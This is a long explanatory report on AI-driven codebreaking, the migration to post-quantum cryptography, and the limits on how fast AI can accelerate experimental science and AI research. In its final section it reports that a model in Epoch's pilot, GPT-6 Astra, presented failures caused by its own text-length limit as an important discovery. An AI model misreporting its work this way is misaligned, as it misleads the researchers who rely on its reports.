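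Alice & Bob's estimate is low in both qubits and time, and it led to headlines such as *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days* (Farkas, 2026). Cat qubits resist one of the two main kinds of error by design, so they need much less correction, but the estimate holds only if the company can build thousands of them that work as well as it assumes. Oratomic's figures also depend on future hardware. Maria Violaris, a quantum physicist at another company, told Chua that the smaller machine mostly combines things that laboratories have shown to work separately, while the faster one relies on more speculative advances.

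Existing quantum computers are far too small. Google's best chip, Willow, has 105 qubits, and the company's own design would need about 4,800 times as many. The largest array of single-atom qubits has 6,100, but as of May 2026 nobody had used it to compute anything. *Avances en el descifrado con hardware público de claves de criptografía* (Alvy, 2026) reported in April that quantum computers had broken only toy elliptic-curve keys.

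### What AI could speed up

Google's leading chip had 53 working qubits in 2019, and that number has only doubled since, while the estimated number needed to break RSA-2048 has fallen at least 200-fold. Qubits have also become much more reliable, but advances in theory have still narrowed the gap more than advances in manufacturing, and AI has become very good at theory.

Better circuits are an obvious target for AI. A circuit is the list of operations a quantum computer carries out, and researchers can test the arithmetic parts on an ordinary computer. Google considered its elliptic-curve circuits too sensitive to publish, so it released only a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others confirm that a circuit exists without seeing it. Aaronson doubted that this would help for long, since other groups now knew that a smaller circuit was possible. By October, Ivezic (2026) had described a circuit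 for the central step of an attack on Bitcoin's curve in *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound*. It needs 893 logical qubits and stays within Google's published limit on the type of operation that uses the most resources.

Better error correction could save even more qubits. At 500 physical qubits per logical qubit, storing 893 logical qubits takes about 450,000 physical qubits. Newer codes, which link distant qubits, typically need about 10 physical qubits per logical qubit, and some need only 2. That would reduce the total to about 9,000 or 1,800, not counting the extra qubits needed for the calculation itself. These codes are mathematical objects, so AI can search for better ones. AI can also help identify which errors have occurred. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaQubit, a neural network, did this more accurately than the best existing methods, though the first version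 was too slow to keep up with a superconducting chip.

AI can propose chip designs too, but people or robots still have to build and test them. Ordinary computers can simulate error correction if the errors follow a simple pattern, but real hardware has problems that the simulation leaves out. Google's researchers, for example, found that cosmic rays could disturb many qubits on a chip at once. Each new design has to be manufactured, cooled, wired and measured, and a better theorem doesn't make any of these steps much faster. Google's researchers also warn against expecting smooth progress, because it depends on overcoming particular barriers to building larger machines. There could be years with little visible change and then a sudden jump.

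Better theory can't remove the need for larger machines. Willow has too few qubits to run the 893-qubit circuit, even if none of them ever made an error. If the number of qubits on the best chip doubled every year, which is much faster than it has grown since 2019, Google would reach its requirement of 500,000 physical qubits in about twelve years. If AI cut that requirement to 50,000, Google would reach it in about nine.

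## What a codebreaker gains, and how fast defenders can respond

A quantum computer that can break real keys is probably years away, but someone could discover an attack that runs on ordinary computers at any time, and AI companies may already have found one. Such an attack might let its owner read messages, forge signatures or take digital money, depending on which code it breaks. These uses differ in how many keys the attacker has to break and how likely the victims are to notice.

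### Reading, forging and taking

An eavesdropper who breaks the key agreement behind secure web connections can read recordings of past traffic as well as new traffic. Collecting recordings for this purpose is known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The NSA in its December notice and President Trump in his June 2026 order on encryption both warned about it, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026).

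Old messages can still be valuable. American codebreakers in the Venona project worked until 1980 on Soviet messages, most of them from the 1940s. In 1949 a message from 1944 helped them identify Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had given the Soviet Union atomic bomb secrets. But most data loses its value much sooner. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin writes that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, but that he doesn't really worry about who will be able to read his Amazon purchase history by then.

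Reading encrypted traffic can also take a lot of work, because browsers and servers normally make fresh keys for each connection and then delete them. If breaking each key took 2⁸⁰ steps, or two weeks on a billion fast machines, an attacker with those machines could read only about 26 connections a year. Some attacks share work between keys. With Pollard's rho method, breaking a million keys on the same elliptic curve takes only about a thousand times as much work as breaking one. Even so, an attack that needs this much computing would mainly suit a government that already knows which few conversations it wants. Older recordings are easier to read, because many websites used to protect every connection with the same long-term RSA key, and breaking a site's key unlocks all its recorded connections from that time.

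Forging needs far fewer keys. A phone maker may sign the updates for hundreds of millions of phones with a single key, and breaking that key could easily be worth two weeks on a billion machines. The attacker would then have to get a fake update onto the phones, for example by controlling a network they use. In 2012 researchers discovered Flame, a spying program that had spread between computers in the Middle East by posing as a Windows update. Its makers had forged a Microsoft certificate by exploiting MD5, the hash function that Chinese researchers had broken in 2004.

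A forged order does not always succeed. In 2016 hackers broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and sent orders to move nearly $1 billion out of its account in New York. The orders had valid credentials, but people at other banks became suspicious and stopped most of them, though the thieves still got away with $81 million.

No bank staff check cryptocurrency payments for fraud. Anyone who works out the private key behind a bitcoin address can sign a payment to themselves, and nobody has the authority to reverse it. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, notes that elliptic curves protect most crypto wallets. Many addresses show only a hash of the public key until the owner spends the money, so a thief would have only a few minutes to work out the private key before the network confirmed the payment. But several million of the roughly 20 million bitcoins are at addresses whose public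 keys anyone can already see. A thief might not get much for them, because the price would collapse once people realised what was happening.

The next table shows which kinds of break allow which uses.

| What fails | Reading | Forging | Taking digital money |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key agreement method only | New traffic and recordings | No | No |
| A signature scheme only | New traffic, by posing as the website | Yes | Yes, if the currency uses that scheme |
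| The elliptic-curve problem | New traffic and recordings | Yes | Yes |
| Factoring | Mostly older recordings, and new traffic by posing as the website | Yes | Rarely, since few currencies use RSA |
| AES | New traffic, recordings and stored files | No | No |
| A hash function | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |

### What stays closed

Even if every public-key code failed, an attacker couldn't read a laptop disk encrypted with AES and a long random key. If the disk is protected by a weak password, though, the attacker can guess it. Backups are often less safe, because many backup systems encrypt the data with AES and then encrypt the AES key with a public key. An attacker who broke the public-key code could recover the AES key and read the backup.

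A codebreaker can't read past traffic that nobody recorded. Computers with no network connection are also out of reach unless someone carries the attack inside. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably reached them on a USB stick. Parts of it had valid digital signatures from two Taiwanese companies, whose keys its makers had apparently stolen. A codebreaker could have forged those signatures without stealing the keys, but would still have needed a way to get the program inside.

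### Enigma

German forces used the Enigma cipher machine in the Second World War. Each time an operator typed a letter, an electric current passed through a set of rotating wheels and lit up a different letter. The choice of wheels and their starting positions were part of the key. Polish mathematicians first broke Enigma in 1932, and Alan Turing and others at Bletchley Park in England built on their work. For much of the war, the Allies could read large amounts of German military messages, often within a day or so.

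Germany could have changed the Enigma machine at any time, so the Allies had to hide what they knew. Before they attacked supply ships in the Mediterranean, for example, they often sent a plane within sight of the crew, so that the Germans would blame the plane. The Germans investigated possible leaks several times and always decided that Enigma was safe. But in February 1942 the submarines in the Atlantic began using a version with a fourth wheel, and the Allies couldn't read their messages for about ten months.

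Historians disagree about how much difference codebreaking made in the Second World War. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park and later led the official history of British wartime intelligence, estimated that it shortened the war by at least two years and probably four. Four years seems a lot, since the United States had an atomic bomb by the summer of 1945 and might have used it against Germany. Clay Blair, a historian of the submarine war, thought other writers had exaggerated the role of codebreaking in the Atlantic, where American shipyards were building ships faster than Germany could sink them.

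John Keegan argued in *Intelligence in War* that knowing an enemy's plans is useless without the strength to stop them. One of his examples is the battle for Crete in May 1941, which the British commander lost even though he knew the main points of the German plan from Enigma messages. The Germans broke codes too, and were reading the cipher that Allied convoys used until the Allies learned of this from Enigma messages and replaced the cipher in June 1943.

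### Crypto AG

In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. They had many of the machines designed with hidden weaknesses so they could read customers' messages. The Washington Post and two European broadcasters told the full story in 2020, relying partly on an internal CIA history. By that account, about 40% of the foreign government messages that American codebreakers read in the 1980s came from the company's machines.

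The operation nearly came to light several times. In April 1986 a bomb in a Berlin nightclub killed three people, two of them American soldiers, and President Reagan said publicly that the United States had intercepted Libyan messages about the attack. Libya used Crypto AG's machines. Iran used them too, and grew suspicious. In 1992 it arrested one of the company's salesmen, who knew nothing about its owners, and held him for nine months. Germany soon gave up its share because it feared exposure, but the CIA carried on until 2018.

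Many customers kept buying the machines despite the rumours. When Argentina became suspicious during the Falklands War in 1982, a company employee flew to Buenos Aires and persuaded officials that only an outdated voice scrambler was at risk.

Crypto AG's owners could read only the messages of countries that bought its machines. The Soviet Union and China never did, so their most important secrets stayed out of reach. A mathematical break would not have this limit, because most of the world uses the same few public-key codes.

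### Using a break without revealing it

A secret way to break encryption is useful only if its owner acts on it, and each action gives the victims a chance to work out what happened. Reading intercepted messages is the easiest use to hide, because a recorded message looks the same whether or not anyone can decrypt it. The risk of discovery comes from acting on what the messages reveal, as it did with the supply ships.

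A forgery is harder to hide because the victim may keep a copy. The cryptographer Marc Stevens examined Flame's forged certificate and found that Flame's makers had used an unpublished version of the attack on MD5. Stealing bitcoin is hardest to hide because every payment appears in a public record. A careful thief might take a few coins at a time and hope the owners blamed a virus. Emptying the largest addresses would bring in much more but would show everyone that bitcoin's signatures could be forged. The most profitable uses of a break are therefore likely to end its usefulness soonest.

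Keeping a break secret is also riskier now than it was in the 1940s. The Allies didn't use Enigma themselves, so they had no need to fix its weaknesses. An American agency that found a flaw in a standard elliptic curve today would leave American banks exposed for as long as it kept the flaw secret. The US government has a process for deciding whether to reveal the security flaws it finds. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that this process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. Nobody outside the NSA can say whether it already knew about the weaknesses that AI companies reported in 2026, but if it did, Soghoian adds, it could have spared everyone a rushed and expensive upgrade.

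### Finding and replacing the old codes

Once defenders know that a code is weak, they have to find everywhere they use it, which is difficult because codes are in websites, door locks, payment terminals, backup tapes and products from suppliers that no longer exist. The NSA's December guidance starts with such an inventory. Defenders should then switch off weak options on their servers, set up new certificate authorities (the organisations that vouch for public keys), reissue certificates, re-sign software, and update the software built into devices. They should isolate or closely watch whatever they can't fix.

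R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) notes that operators can change some settings immediately, but that making all the changes will take months or years. Some steps also have to wait for others. For example, nobody can issue new certificates until there is an authority to issue them.

Key agreement is the easier part to replace. A browser and a server already choose the best method that both support, so only those two need updating, and older browsers keep working. Ryan reports that most web servers and browsers now support ML-KEM, and that Signal, iMessage and the remote login program OpenSSH use it too. The main drawback is that each side sends about 1,100 or 1,200 bytes in the most common version, instead of 32.

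Signatures are harder to protect. Even if a website gets a post-quantum certificate, a forger can still impersonate it to any browser that accepts the old kind. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, explains that logins and certificates are secure only once no vulnerable keys remain in the chain of trust. Someone eventually has to switch off the old signature schemes, and every device that can't handle the new ones then stops working. The new signatures are also larger, at 2,420 bytes for the smallest version of ML-DSA compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve scheme.

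For systems that can't switch yet, the NSA suggests RSA with 3,072-bit keys or the larger P-384 curve. Valsorda warns that these are only stopgaps. According to Constantin, Matthew Prince of Cloudflare is more pessimistic and told engineers to assume that RSA is affected too.

Defenders can also hurt themselves by hurrying. Ryan thinks people who already use the post-quantum standards are more likely to lose data through a mistake in a rushed change than through Anthropic's lattice results. Soghoian fears a repeat of the worldwide effort to fix the Y2K date bug in the 1990s, but without the years of planning and testing. R Street Institute distinguishes "immediately begin" from "immediately finish", and expects the second to cause outages.

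### Hybrids, agility and fallbacks

A hybrid combines two codes so that an attacker has to break both. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the number 17 using an elliptic curve and on 20 using ML-KEM. They add the two and subtract 26 to keep the result between 0 and 25, which gives them 11 as their key. If Eve breaks the curve, she learns 17, but the other number could be anything in that range, and so could the key. Real systems use much larger numbers and put both through a hash function.

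If each code had a 5% chance of failing over some period, and the failures were independent, there would be only a 0.25% chance of both failing. But the failures may not be independent. The same AI model could attack both codes, and a quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve code anyway.

The most common hybrid on the web pairs ML-KEM with a 256-bit curve called X25519. Valsorda infers from the NSA's list of unapproved methods that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", but the agency has not confirmed this. If he is right, this hybrid now depends almost entirely on ML-KEM. He still recommends it because ML-KEM seems to be holding up and the hybrid is already widely available. The NSA long advised against hybrids but now accepts them. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, reports that NIST has confirmed a way to certify them.

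CIRG encourages hybrids whose parts rest on different mathematics. It also asks NIST to standardise more kinds of public-key cryptography, even if they are slower. In 2025 NIST chose HQC, which is based on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM. A hybrid of the two would be safer against quantum computers than one that includes an elliptic curve, but it would send several times as much data.

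Cryptographic agility means building systems so that people can quickly swap one code for another. Web browsers are fairly agile, but a car, an electricity meter or a satellite may have its code fixed in a chip for 15 years. Agility also includes removing old codes, because leaving them available can be dangerous. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick many browsers and servers into using 512-bit RSA keys, a leftover from US export rules of the 1990s.

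Agility also depends on the signature scheme for updates. A phone that receives a new code in an update uses this scheme to check that the update is genuine. If the scheme has already been broken, an attacker can send a fake update that the phone will accept. Manufacturers therefore need to replace the scheme before it breaks.

Hash-based signatures are a good choice for this, because they don't use lattices or elliptic curves and stay secure as long as the hash function does. Stern (2026) lists LMS and XMSS among the methods that the NSA approves for signing software in national security systems. With these schemes, the signer has to track which of the small keys inside them have been used, because each is safe for only one signature. If someone restores an old backup and reuses a key, an attacker may be able to forge signatures. NIST has also standardised SLH-DSA, which avoids this problem,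 but its signatures take up at least 7,856 bytes, which hardly matters for a large software update but would slow down web pages.

### Deadlines and progress

The dates in the next table come from Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), Cloudflare (2026), Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026), EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), and the joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI.

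| Date | Who | What |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Buyers for US national security systems | All new purchases must use post-quantum codes |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Finish moving their own systems, with critical ones earlier |
| 2027 | Cloudflare | Finish its own move, two years earlier than it had planned |
| 2029 | Google | Finish its own move |
| 31 December 2030 | The most important US federal systems | Replace key agreement |
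| 31 December 2031 | The most important US federal systems | Replace signatures |
| End of 2035 | Users of NIST's standards | Stop using RSA and elliptic curves |

Otto describes 2030 as the deadline for the whole federal government, but Matishak and Martin report that agencies have until 2035 to finish. Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post Quantum Cryptography* also gives 2035 for existing national security systems, but it describes the rules before the June order.

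These dates may change. NIST published its timetable on 27 October 2026. Five weeks later, NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, and Soghoian reports that the agency will soon bring its own dates forward. Britain's NCSC also called for urgent action, but within its existing timetable, which runs to 2035.

Progress is uneven. In October 2025 Cloudflare reported that more than half of the human web traffic it handled used post-quantum key agreement, and the share has probably grown since. But this figure covers only the link between the browser and Cloudflare. Cloudflare often fetches the page from the website's own server over a second link, which may still use an older method (GeekRadar, *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests*, 2026). Someone who recorded the traffic on that second link could read the page later if they became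 able to break the older method.

Signatures are much further behind. Ryan has seen some systems use ML-DSA to sign software and certificates, but few protocols use it so far. R Street Institute reports that as of September, only 16 post-quantum products had the security certification that US federal buyers need.

### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for whether an organisation is moving fast enough. Let x be the number of years its data must stay secret, y the number of years it needs to change its codes, and z the number of years until someone can break the old ones. The organisation has a problem if

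x + y > z.

It will keep using the old code for y years, and the last message it sends in that code has to stay secret for another x years. The next table assumes that changing codes takes four years, and shows what happens if someone breaks the old code in ten years or in three.

| Data | x | x + y | Break in 10 years | Break in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login codes that expire in a minute | 0 | 4 | Safe | Exposed |
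| Plans for a company merger | 1 | 5 | Safe | Exposed |
| Medical records | 50 | 54 | Exposed | Exposed |
| Names of secret agents | 75 | 79 | Exposed | Exposed |

The company and the hospital are exposed in different ways. If the break comes in three years, only merger plans from the last two years of the changeover are at risk, because the earlier ones will no longer matter. The company could avoid the problem by finishing the changeover in two years. The hospital can't, because some of the records it has already sent will still be sensitive when the break comes. When data must stay secret for longer than the time until the break (x > z), even replacing all the encryption today would be too late for existing recordings and would only stop the collection from growing.

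The test also applies to forgery, but most signatures only have to hold while people rely on them, so x is close to zero and the test becomes whether y is greater than z. For a car whose signature check is fixed in a chip, y may be the rest of the car's life.

The inequality is easiest to use when defenders can estimate z. For a quantum attack, they can compare the number of qubits in the best quantum computers with the number the attack needs. They might misjudge the date by many years, but they would probably see large machines being built. A mathematical attack may give no sign until it works. Its discoverer may also keep it secret, in which case z is already zero and the defenders don't know.

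Suppose, for illustration, that a code has a 2% chance each year of suddenly failing. The chance that it fails during a four-year migration is 8%, and finishing in two years reduces this to 4%. But a medical record that someone captures today and that must stay private for 50 years has a 64% chance of exposure, however quickly the hospital migrates. Because a sudden break would come without warning, it makes sense to protect long-lived secrets before there is any sign of one.

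A codebreaking algorithm could also spread faster than quantum computers. Only a few governments and companies could afford the first large quantum computers, and they would need years to build more. An algorithm can be copied in seconds, and if it needs little computing power, anyone with a copy can use it, including criminals.

History suggests that y, the time defenders need to switch, is usually long. Researchers published the first serious attack on SHA-1, a hash function that websites relied on for their certificates, in 2005. The major browsers stopped accepting those certificates in 2017, the same year that other researchers produced the first two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Defenders had twelve years and needed nearly all of them. They could move much faster in an emergency, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their switch in about seven months. But these are rich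 technology companies that understand the problem, while a small hospital has to wait for its suppliers.

### Life without public-key codes

All these plans assume there is a secure public-key system to move to. If AI broke lattice-based systems and the alternatives, the world would resemble Impagliazzo's Minicrypt, where symmetric ciphers still work but public-key encryption doesn't. People would then have to share their symmetric keys some other way.

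This would be familiar to governments. The hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963, used one-time pads on paper tape, and each country delivered its tapes through its embassy in the other's capital. Modern couriers could carry far more key material. An AES-256 key is 32 bytes, so a one-terabyte memory card can hold about 31 billion of them, several for every person on Earth.

The hard part is getting the right keys to the right people. If 1,000 employees each wanted a separate key for every colleague, the company would need 499,500 keys. With a trusted server in the middle, it needs only 1,000, one for each employee. Many people already carry keys that could work this way, since the chip in a bank card contains a secret that the bank also knows. To buy something from an unfamiliar online shop, a customer might do the following:

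1. The customer's phone reads the bank card and asks the bank for a connection to the shop.
2. The bank makes up a new random key and sends one copy to the customer, encrypted with the card's key.
3. The bank sends another copy to the shop, encrypted with a key that the bank and the shop already share.
4. The customer and the shop use the new key with AES, as they would today.

Shopping would feel much the same, but the bank, like anyone who runs a central key service, could read everything. If the bank's computers failed, its customers could not connect to anyone new. A hacker who copied the bank's list of keys could read every conversation it had arranged, including past ones that had been recorded.

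Friends could avoid the intermediary by meeting once and scanning a code on each other's phones, after which they could exchange private messages for years with a symmetric cipher. People who have never met would lose the most. A whistleblower who wants to contact a journalist today can look up the journalist's public key and send an encrypted message. Without public-key codes, the whistleblower would have to trust an intermediary, post a letter, or visit the journalist in person.

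## How far AI can speed up experimental science

A codebreaker can often find and test an attack using only computers. Most other scientists have to wait for physical processes, such as cells growing or patients recovering. AI that far outperformed people at mathematics might therefore produce new drugs or materials only a little faster than people do. Some well-known forecasts are much higher, at up to a century of progress in a decade.

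### The case for a century in a decade

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies, and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses that it would achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". Besides analysing data, it would run the research, either by controlling laboratory robots or by telling people which experiments to do, as a professor does with graduate students.

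Amodei thinks about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people tend to make these discoveries, and could often have made them much earlier. Biologists first noticed CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He concludes that biology is short of ingenuity, which AI could supply. But some of that delay was due to a lack of data. Researchers worked out what CRISPR was for in 2005 by matching pieces of it to the genes of viruses, and few viral gene sequences were available in the 1980s.

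In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% for human research effort. AI's grows so fast because the computing power for running models increases 2.5 times a year, while the amount needed to run a given model falls about tenfold. Once AI does as much research as all human scientists, it would soon do much more than they do, even if its growth slowed greatly.

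MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for two kinds of diminishing returns. Researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work, and discoveries get harder as a field matures. Computer chips are an example of the second. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) cites an estimate that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. With both effects included, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold to achieve a century of progress in a decade. In their conservative scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold, enough for more than 300 years of progress.

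That calculation leaves out experiments. To allow for them, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that AI research effort would have to grow ten times as much as it otherwise would, and they still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. But this correction assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Amodei gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes and gains little by hiring more pilots. If research is like that, a ten-million-fold increase in thinking may achieve little more than a thousandfold increase would.

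### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only until the other parts take up nearly all the time. Suppose a research project takes ten years, half of it thinking and half experiments, and AI makes the thinking 100 times faster. The five years of thinking shrink to 18 days, but the experiments still take five years, so the project goes only about twice as fast. If nine-tenths of the project is thinking, the nine years of thinking shrink to 33 days and one year of experiments remains, so the project goes about nine times as fast.

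If thinking takes up a share p of a project's time and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes 1 / (1 − p + p/s) times faster.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In the half-and-half project, making the thinking 1,000 times faster instead of 100 times would save another 16 days. Halving the number of experiments would save two and a half years. If better planning halved their number and robots halved the time each one took, the project would take about 1.3 years, nearly eight times faster than it originally was. So once thinking is fast, almost all further gains have to come from changing the experiments.

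### Fewer experiments, and more at once

Better planning can save a lot of time. Suppose one of 1,024 samples is contaminated and a test takes a day. Testing the samples one at a time takes about 512 days on average. A faster method is to number the samples from 0 to 1,023 in ten-digit binary. The first test mixes every sample whose first digit is 1, the second mixes every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. A positive result means that digit of the contaminated sample's number is 1, and a negative result means it is 0, so the ten results together identify the sample. All ten tests can run on the same day.

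A superintelligent AI couldn't guarantee an answer with nine tests, because nine yes-or-no results have only 512 possible combinations. It could do better only if it already had reason to suspect some samples more than others.

Many experiments have to run in sequence, because the result of one determines what to try next. A laboratory with enough robots could instead run every experiment it might need at the same time. For a chain of four yes-or-no experiments, it would run 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 and use only the four that turned out to matter. A chain of ten would take 1,023. This approach also requires researchers to list the possible outcomes beforehand, and the most valuable results are often unexpected.

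Robots can work 168 hours a week instead of 40, but they can't make cells grow faster. Human cells in a dish typically take about a day to divide. A laboratory mouse lives for two or three years, so it takes about that long to find out whether a drug lengthens its life.

Simulation could avoid some of this waiting. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, which MacAskill and Moorhouse compare to millions of years of a researcher's work. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 shapes that researchers determined in laboratories over half a century. Most of biology has no comparable collection of clean data, and AI would have to run many experiments to create one.

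Some systems are also hard to predict however good the model is. If small errors in a forecast double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only ten days. Amodei accepts limits of this kind, and he expects experiments to slow AI down a lot at first. He thinks AI would gradually find ways around many of these limits, for example by inventing tests on cells that replace tests on animals. This seems right, but the timing is very uncertain because the new tests have to be checked against the old ones.

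### Why drug trials take years

Moderna's COVID vaccine shows how little of a project's time thinking can take. The company settled the design in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December. Designing it instantly would have saved only two days, though the design relied on many years of earlier research, which AI might have shortened.

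Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The arithmetic supports him, because much better drugs need much smaller trials to show that they work. Suppose half of patients recover without treatment. If a drug raises this to 55%, a trial needs about 1,560 patients in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. If it raises recovery to 90%, about 20 in each group are enough. Amodei thinks a much better drug could realistically take about a year from start to finish.

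Safety testing is harder to speed up. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of at least one case occurring, no matter how well the drug works. If a harm takes five years to appear, researchers have to follow patients for five years to observe it.

Researchers can get answers faster by measuring a substitute for the result that matters, but the substitute can mislead them. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, reasonably expecting this to prevent sudden deaths. A large American trial then found that patients on two of these drugs died at about two and a half times the rate of patients on a placebo. AI might have predicted this, but someone would still have had to test the prediction, and a regulator would have had to be willing to rely on it.

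### AI in the laboratory

AI has already chosen experiments that worked. In a 2025 paper in Nature, Kyle Swanson and colleagues at Stanford and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub described a "virtual lab" in which language-model agents with different specialities held meetings directed by a human researcher. The agents chose design programs and used them to modify four known nanobodies (small antibody fragments) to bind to newer variants of the COVID virus. People made and tested all 92 designs. Two showed promising new binding, but a nanobody that binds to a virus in a test is still far from being a treatment for patients.

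Robin, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse, also interpreted the results. It looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature, suggested helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away waste, and proposed drugs that might do so. People tested the drugs on cells, and Robin analysed the data and chose the next round of tests. It settled on ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. FutureHouse reported in May 2025 that the whole project, including building Robin, had taken two and a half months. Testing whether ripasudil helps patients would take much longer.

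In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which robots did most of the physical work. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein without living cells, the robots prepared and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of the protein was 40% below the previous best. Problems like this suit AI best because thousands of quick tests can run side by side and the mixtures can be ranked by a single number. Each round still had to finish before GPT-5 could design the next, and people still had to prepare and load ingredients. The team also tested only one protein.

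In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 new materials in 17 days. Chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the data and concluded that none of them was new. The lab's software had misread X-ray measurements, often mistaking a known compound with a disordered structure for a new one with an ordered structure. Faster experiments are of little use if nobody can trust the interpretation of their results.

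Together these projects show that AI can propose useful experiments and sometimes carry out a whole research cycle with little help, but they don't show that a whole experimental field is moving ten times faster.

### Measuring AI researchers

Better measurements exist for AI research itself, where most experiments run on computers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model can complete it half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this figure is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Most of these tasks involve software. A model that fails half the time can still be very useful to a programmer, who can run it again,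 but a six-month animal study is much more expensive to repeat.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
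| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The October rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In September, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that people had stepped in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

By OpenAI's count, agents now put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human work, but that doesn't make research four times faster. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* notes that hard-to-automate tasks could slow progress as they take up more of researchers' time, and so could a shortage of computing power. Under Amdahl's law, computing power could limit the overall speedup here as mouse experiments do in biology.

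Anthropic let METR examine its internal data to measure how much faster the company's research had become. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the change. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

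Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, thinks a twofold speed-up rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, which some economists had endorsed (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). He thinks it doesn't rule out a later shortage of computing power, which he always considered more plausible. Under Amdahl's law, a twofold speed-up is also the most AI could achieve if half the work were experiments it could not shorten. The figure alone therefore can't show whether AI research is close to a ceiling or has only started to accelerate.

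### Work that is hard to check

Nearly all the strongest results involve work that a computer can check, which also makes the work easy to train models on. A developer training a model to choose good research topics might have to wait years to find out which topics were good, and experts might still disagree.

METR included some work of this kind in its tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its own researchers judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

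Epoch AI tried to automate its own jobs, which include planning research projects, analysing data and designing charts. Staff graded the models by the standards they apply to human colleagues, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models averaged 65% in October. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on text length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing, an error similar to one made by the A-Lab's software.

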